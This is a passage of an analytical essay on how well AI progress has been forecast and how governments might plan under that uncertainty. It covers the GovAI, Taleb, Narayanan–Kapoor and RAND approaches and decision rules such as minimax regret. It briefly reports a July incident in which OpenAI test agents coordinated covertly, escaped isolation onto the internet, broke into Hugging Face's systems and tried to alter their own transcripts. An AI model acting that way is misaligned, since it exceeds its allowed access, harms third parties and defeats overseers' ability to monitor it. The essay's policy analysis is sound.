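None of these results was a black swan for people who followed the field. Taleb's definition requires that nothing in the past point convincingly to the event, but forecasters had named the problems, argued about them and given them probabilities. The results may well have been black swans for a mathematician who had ruled out seeing them in their lifetime.

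The Navier-Stokes solution was closer to a predicted event that came early. A 20% chance over five years is about 4% a year if the chance is the same each year. The LEAP question also required the Clay Institute's acceptance, which takes at least two years, so a solution had to appear within about three years to count. That raises the figure to about 7% a year. An event with a 7% chance is surprising, but forecasters should expect many of them. Hassabis's prediction was off by only a few months, though it was about the wrong company.

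The forecasting error on the Riemann hypothesis looks more like a failure to extend a trend. After September and October, a median forecast of 2035 was very hard to justify. The forecasters had some excuse, because although the direction of the trend was obvious, nobody knew how to estimate from a series of solved problems when a harder one would be solved. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed by the institute, had said he did not know whether test scores were a useful guide to Millennium problems.

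Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, a betting market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

### Three kinds of surprise

People use "unpredictable" for three different failures, and forecasting deals with them unequally well.

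| Kind of surprise | Example | How forecasters did |
|---|---|---|
| The date of an expected capability | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | They named the event but expected it years later |
| The consequences of a capability | AI companies' revenue; public concern about AI | They made large errors in both directions |
| An event nobody listed | OpenAI drops a category of risk | They had made no forecast to score |

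Forecasting works best for predicting when something will happen. Even if the predicted date is wrong, people who have put the question on a list know what to watch for and can revise the date as evidence comes in. A government that expected capable AI hackers in 2030 and got them in 2026 would have lost four years of preparation, but it would have known what to prepare for.

AI's consequences are harder to predict than its capabilities because they depend on what customers, voters and officials do with those capabilities. Forecasters also have less data about consequences. AI's test scores go back years, but few people have measured how much AI helps a novice make a weapon. LEAP will provide a better test of forecasts about consequences in 2030. Its median expert expects that by then AI will assist in 18% of American working hours, use 7% of the country's electricity and provide daily companionship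 to 15% of adults.

The scores leave out events that no question asked about. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the danger that AI could manipulate people, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so the question had no answer. Questions about when AI would solve a great problem also had not allowed for a proof that could be verified but not understood. On 6 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reported that the institute was withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof, because checking by computer is not enough under its rules.

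The wording of a question can matter more than the forecaster's view of AI. Mayland had read the Clay Institute's rules, which require a solution to have been in print for two years, so he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. If the institute keeps to its rules, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" and his Brier score on it will be 0.0004, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. He deserves credit for reading the rules carefully, but his 2% would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027.

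Question writers can prepare for unlisted events to some extent by adding an "other" option or by counting how often their questions fail to fit what happens. That might show how common such surprises are, but not what the next one will be. A good record on listed questions is no evidence of skill at predicting unlisted events, just as skill at yes-or-no questions was no evidence, in Taleb's dispute with Tetlock, of skill at judging how large an event will be.

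### Errors in one direction

Repeatedly underestimating AI is different from being unable to predict it. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of forecasts into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose one forecaster predicts four milestones 4, 5, 5 and 6 years too late. The average error is 5 years, the variance is 0.5, and the average squared error is 25.5. A second forecaster is 5 years too late twice and 5 years too early twice. The average error is zero, the variance is 25, and the average squared error is 25. The two look about equally bad by average squared error, but the first could subtract five years from every date and be within a year each time. No such adjustment would help the second, so only the second record suggests that the milestones were unpredictable.

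The record on AI's abilities looks more like the first forecaster's. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament, on LEAP's task-length question and on the mathematics questions all underestimated progress. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. But they had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so the adjustment has to differ by subject.

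AI forecasts look too slow partly because forecasts that are too fast take longer to fail. If forecasters expect an event in 2035, it can prove them too slow by happening early, but they can't be proved too fast until 2035 has passed. The surprises seen by 2026 are therefore mostly events that came early. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as a test score at the end of 2025, don't have this problem. Forecasters were also too slow on these questions on the whole, but by less, and on software problems they were too fast.

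An adjustment also works only while the cause of the error persists. Forecasters who have already learned from 2026 may no longer predict dates that are too late, and subtracting years from their new dates would repeat the P versus NP market's mistake. The right correction also depends on who is forecasting. AI 2027 predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, so moving its dates earlier would have made its predictions for that year worse.

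## What each view tells planners to do

Negotiating treaties, building power stations and training inspectors takes years, so governments and firms must commit money while people still disagree about the pace of AI. Each view comes with its own advice on how to do that.

### Acting before the window closes

People who expect an intelligence explosion worry most about running out of time. In their September 2026 GovAI paper, Chan and his co-authors argue that progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They calculate that if research kept producing gains as it has in the past and nothing else slowed progress, AI could advance ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and few legislatures can pass a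 bill in that time.

Their proposals have three aims.

| Aim | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| See how far companies have automated AI research | Standard reports to governments; independent auditors inside companies | Officials must decide which companies the rules cover |
| Steer or slow an explosion | Safety requirements for each expansion; a speed limit on gains in capability; the means to pause particular work in a data centre | Governments could abuse these powers, and delay has costs |
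| Prepare society | Emergency plans for job losses, international crises and loss of control; medical defences; AI tools that help citizens challenge unlawful uses of AI | Many safeguards take years to build |

Companies use their newest systems internally first, so an explosion could begin without outsiders noticing. GovAI therefore recommends embedded auditors. Chan and his co-authors cite as examples the American nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the agency that supervises national banks. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research, which would help outsiders measure the feedback loop.

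The July incident at OpenAI strengthened the case for running some AI research on isolated networks. The company was running about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, each isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A network with no internet connection would probably have prevented the break-in, but not the message board.

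Powers to slow research are riskier, because a government could use a badly designed rule to hold back every company except a favourite, and any delay postpones medical cures. Chan and his co-authors tell policymakers to weigh these costs, but do not say how likely an explosion would have to be to justify a speed limit.

AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture vaccines, deliver them and inject them one person at a time. Equal progress in design would therefore still favour the attacker, which strengthens the case for early physical preparation.

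MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue more broadly for acting early. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and ask readers to imagine the discoveries of the century after 1925 arriving by 1935. In that case, governments would have had to deal with nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet within a few years of each other.

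One reply is that people should work only on making AI share human goals. If they succeed, superintelligent AI can solve the other problems, and if they fail, the other problems won't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. But they give several reasons why other problems cannot wait:

- Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a government, and would then control the more advanced AI that came later.
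- Some opportunities expire. They expect major new agreements on outer space around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years with little change.
- Some work takes years however good the technology is, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing a bad leader.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of such a bargain is a promise between the United States and China that whoever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. Both options give the same average share, so the argument requires diminishing returns. If the value of a share rises with its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. A government that cares mainly about beating its rival might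 still prefer to gamble. They also concede that making the promise credible would be very hard.

Even people who agree on the need to act quickly can disagree about what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to slow an explosion, including starting it sooner, because faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. If that theory of the jump is wrong, the policy would only speed up AI. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, instead proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Under its plan, countries would also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a computing version of the nuclear stand-off.

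MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which is no use if bought after a fire has started. The comparison works well for inexpensive measures. A measure that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the chance of needing it is above 1%. If it costs 30, that chance must be above 30%, so more drastic plans depend more on the forecast.

### Cutting exposure and avoiding ruin

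Taleb's advice depends much less on forecasts. In his 2012 book *Antifragile*, he argues that it is far easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. An engineer can see that a bridge has no spare supports without knowing which lorry will bring it down.

Variation harms fragile things even when the average stays the same. Taleb's example is a grandmother who is comfortable at 70 °F but would not survive an hour at 0 °F followed by an hour at 140 °F, although the average is still 70. Robust things withstand shocks, and what Taleb calls antifragile things gain from them. Air travel is antifragile as a system because investigators learn from each crash, even though the crash harms the passengers.

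Taleb's barbell strategy combines great caution with small, bold bets and avoids everything in between. Suppose an investor puts $90 into government bonds and $10 into risky start-ups. If every start-up fails, she still has about $90. If the start-ups together return twenty times the $10, she has about $290. An investor who puts all $100 into "medium-risk" shares relies on an estimate of their risk, and such estimates are least reliable when tails are fat.

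A hospital could apply the same idea by experimenting freely with AI in a few offices while making sure emergency care can run without it. Taleb also defends spare capacity that looks wasteful in normal times, such as a second kidney. For a firm, that might mean a second AI supplier and staff who still know how to do the work. A safe side is difficult to find, though, since even a translation agency that refuses to use AI is exposed to it.

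The case for caution is strongest when a loss would be final. If an activity carries a 1% chance of ruin every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or 37%, however profitable the other years are. In 2014 Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors used this reasoning to defend a version of the precautionary principle. Their version covers only irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, and it requires people who want to introduce a technology with that risk to show that it is safe. They applied the principle to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power, because they considered reactor accidents local.

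Critics replied that there was no plausible way for such crops to ruin the whole world. If they are right, applying the principle still requires somebody to judge what is plausible, which is the kind of estimate it was meant to avoid. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A ban on AI that designs drugs would also harm people, though nobody could identify them. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule against catastrophes, which is close to what Taleb and his co-authors want.

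Under that narrower rule, most uses of AI would need no special treatment. A chatbot that misleads a customer does limited harm, and the company can withdraw it. AI that helps someone make a pathogen, or that copies itself beyond its operators' control, is a much better candidate for special treatment.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to military planning. It advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. The strategy is not meant to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

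### Resilience, and caution about drastic steps

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust prediction too, but they worry less about ruin. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they advise policymakers to respond nimbly to effects nobody foresaw instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". They note that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario made accurate predictions about technology, but that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

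They call their approach resilience. In their view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives buyers, professional bodies, regulators and courts many chances to intervene. A government can strengthen all of these without knowing what the next model will do. A RAND paper on resilience applies much the same idea to competition between nations. It treats deployment as more important than development, and draws lessons from civil defence and American preparations for terrorism after 2001.

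In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against drastic measures that rest on uncertain forecasts. If governments allowed only a few trusted companies to develop advanced AI, they would concentrate power and create single points of failure. This could leave society worse off if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

The July incident is awkward for this view because OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing, before any customer had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company deploys AI whenever it lets agents act, even internally. Under that definition, regulators would need access to AI laboratories as well as hospitals and banks, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would be closer to that of Chan and his co-authors.

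Planners who define transformative AI by its effects can rehearse for those effects. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games in which players faced severe economic disruption from advanced AI. The players identified the abilities, plans and policies they thought governments would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. Such games can reveal practical gaps, for example that no agency has the authority to extend unemployment benefits quickly, but the players' opinions are not evidence that the plans would work.

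### Choosing without agreed probabilities

To see how a planner might compare this advice, suppose a government must choose between three plans. Under Plan A, it assumes slow change and spends nothing extra. Under Plan B, it assumes runaway progress and spends heavily to prepare. Under Plan C, it adopts hedges it can reverse, such as emergency plans, trained staff and contracts it can cancel. The numbers are made-up losses, so lower is better.

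| Plan | Slow change | Fast change | Runaway progress | Unforeseen shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plan for slow change | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| B: plan for runaway progress | 30 | 15 | 40 | 50 |
| C: reversible hedges | 10 | 20 | 55 | 25 |

The usual method is to choose the plan with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by probability. Suppose one adviser gives the four futures probabilities of 80%, 14%, 3% and 3%. For plan A, the expected loss is

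0.80 × 0 + 0.14 × 40 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.03 × 60 = 10.4

The result is 28.8 for B and 13.2 for C, so this adviser recommends A. Another adviser gives probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The expected losses become 16.0 for A, 28.5 for B and 15.0 for C, so the second adviser recommends C. The two advisers differ by only ten percentage points on the chance of slow change, and past AI forecasts have included much larger errors.

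Minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, is a way to choose a plan without using probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the plan that does best in that future. The planner finds each plan's largest regret across the possible futures and chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Slow change | Fast change | Runaway progress | Unforeseen shock | Largest regret |
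|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

C wins because it is never far from the best plan, although it is the best only if there is an unforeseen shock.

Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. Adding a plan that nobody wants can also change the choice. Suppose someone proposes plan D, which loses 5 if progress runs away and 60 in every other future. Regret under runaway progress is now measured against D's loss of 5. C's largest regret rises to 50 and B's only to 35, so the rule now selects B. A planner who looked only at the worst possible loss would choose B even without D, because B never loses more than 50 and C can lose 55.

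Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, is more useful for problems with many possible futures. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to guard against them and test it again. When RAND tried this with a water agency in southern California, the agency's plan was most vulnerable to a combination of less rain, less water soaking into the ground and cuts in imported supplies. People who disagreed about the climate could still agree that these were the plan's weak points.

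In the invented example, plan C's weak point is runaway progress. Suppose the government could add to the plan a legal power to pause AI research, and that this would increase the loss by 2 in every future but reduce it by 20 if progress ran away. C's loss in that future would fall from 55 to 37, making its worst case better than B's. On expected loss alone, the power is worth having only if the chance of runaway progress is above 10%. Neither adviser puts the chance that high, so the government would have reason to add the power only if it gave extra weight to the worst case.

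### Commitments that wait for evidence

A government can also decide now what it will do if it sees a particular warning sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour such "if-then commitments" because they impose little burden unless the condition is met. They suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may seem modest, and people may never agree that something serious is happening.

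Anthropic could reach that point early in 2027 if AI's share of its research keeps rising at the recent pace. Anthropic's figures do not cover the whole field, and the company may define research work differently from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Still, a government that adopted their trigger today might have only weeks to decide how to respond.

A trigger must also leave enough time to act. If a dangerous ability doubles every d months and a government needs m months to respond, the trigger can be no higher than

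dangerous level ÷ 2^(m/d)

METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, a government that needs 18 months to respond must act when AI reaches 1/32 of the dangerous level. At the older pace of about seven months, it could wait until about a sixth. Lower triggers produce more false alarms, so faster progress makes trigger-based policy harder. If having laws and trained staff ready cut the response time to 3.6 months, the trigger could be half of the dangerous level.

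Flood planners already use triggers. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, decisions about London's future defences depend partly on measured sea-level rise, so the city doesn't have to pay now for protection it may never need. But the sea rises slowly, and anyone can measure it. AI companies hold most of the data on their own progress, and a company close to a trigger would have an incentive to change how it measures that progress.

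Independent measurement would reduce this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform particular fields. They regard this capability as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so people in a field would respond to a warning by looking for changes in actual use.

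### RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy

A 2026 paper from RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open on the way to superintelligence. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 473* that this "Freedom of Action" strategy aims to secure American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives and keeps its agency. RAND considers it too early to choose a more specific strategy because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

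The paper describes seven such strategies. In three of them, people and advanced AI coexist. The United States could seek dominance and suppress its rivals, develop superintelligence jointly with a group of countries that includes China, or rely on informal coordination and the ability to recover from accidents. Another three aim to block or survive superintelligence through a verified global halt, deterrence backed by a willingness to destroy foreign AI programmes, or, as a last resort, hardened and self-sufficient settlements. The last is acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe.

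The best choice depends on the answers to five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for acceleration is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it is more attractive | Restrain it, suppress it or protect people in other ways |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
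| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense, if the United States can keep its lead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some can continue dangerous work while others hold back |

Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and no one knows which is right. RAND therefore recommends spending money now on measures that would be useful under many of those combinations. The United States would invest in AI safety and in sharing AI's benefits. It would overhaul its national security institutions and build tools to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad and to verify agreements. It would also help citizens, firms and governments respond to crises, partly through plans they write in advance.

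Verification tools can be good value because they have several uses. A global halt and joint development with China would both require verification, and an American government would also want it if it had to judge whether a rival was close to a breakthrough. Tools that cost 2 units and would save 50 when needed are worth buying if there is more than a 4% chance that the government will need them and they will work.

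However, keeping every option open may be impossible. To preserve its chance of dominance, the United States would have to stay well ahead, but a large American lead could make China less willing to agree to a halt. Some options expire if nobody uses them, and a government can use "keeping options open" as an excuse for postponing a hard decision. The strategy therefore needs dates or triggers for choosing between options.

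Its two goals can also conflict. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* explains why with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Some reasons apply to everybody, such as the badness of suffering, while others come from a person's role, such as a president's duty to American citizens. Nagel held that both are legitimate and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them. A race that makes Americans safer but increases the danger to everyone would count as a gain under the second kind of reason and a loss under the first. Anyone drawing up a table of losses faces the same problem, because they have to decide whose losses to include.

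The essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* suggests writing plans for cooperation now, without committing to them, in case support for competition weakens. Its reason is lasting uncertainty, since no country in an arms race can confidently predict how AI will advance, what its rivals will build or how a war between AI-equipped armies would end.

Clark complains that the United States now mostly follows the acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. He co-founded an AI company, so he has an interest in the matter, but here he is arguing for spending on safety.

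### Whether an explosion is the right question

Smith is increasingly sceptical that planners are debating the right question. He writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow or pause AI to prevent an explosion. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion, so even people who reject an explosion would have only fourteen years to prepare.

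The invented example partly supports him. A planner who had ruled out slow change and unforeseen shocks would choose plan B whether progress was fast or runaway. Many real decisions are similar. A country that needs better protection against cyberattacks or engineered diseases needs it in both cases, and would gain little by waiting for economists to measure the feedback loop.

But the answer does affect decisions about slowing research. In the example, the power to pause was worth having only if runaway progress was likely enough or the government cared especially about the worst case. The time available matters too, because a country can train a new generation of specialists and replace old computer systems in fourteen years, but with only two it must rely largely on the people and equipment it already has.

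### Measures that every view supports

Some measures make sense under all three kinds of advice, though for different reasons.

| Measure | For people who expect an explosion | For people who fear black swans | For people who see a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report incidents and what their AI can do | Shows whether an explosion has begun | Lets people learn from small accidents | Shows which harms are real |
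| Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | AI may speed up threats more than protection | Limits losses whatever the cause | Makes misuse less damaging |
| Emergency plans that officials rehearse | There would be no time to write them later | A plan for a power failure works whatever caused it | Institutions are slow to react |
| Officials who understand AI and can use it | Government must keep up | Skilled staff can notice and fix failures | Good adoption depends on skill |
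| Help for people who lose their jobs | Losses could be sudden | Fewer households face ruin | Work will change even if AI spreads slowly |

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on goals instead of measures. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it and rival powers are stable enough to let that happen.

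*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) calls steps of this kind "no-regret", but few measures fully fit that description. In the invented example, plan C has a regret of 10 if change is slow, because the government has paid for hedges it did not need. "Low-regret" would be more accurate and would remind planners to check the price. Incident reports cost little, but a large vaccine stockpile or a generous benefit system is expensive.

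Agreement on a measure also doesn't guarantee that governments will carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even the relatively easy measures to be a huge challenge, and see little hope for radical ones if governments fail at these. Their warning has some force, since a government that can't get companies to report a break-in probably couldn't enforce a worldwide limit on the pace of AI research.

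The shared measures do not settle whether governments should ever use such a limit. Chan and his co-authors want governments to have the means ready. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic controls could do more harm than the AI they are meant to contain. The decision would depend, under the precautionary principle of Taleb and his co-authors, on whether a failure could spread everywhere and whether anyone could undo it.
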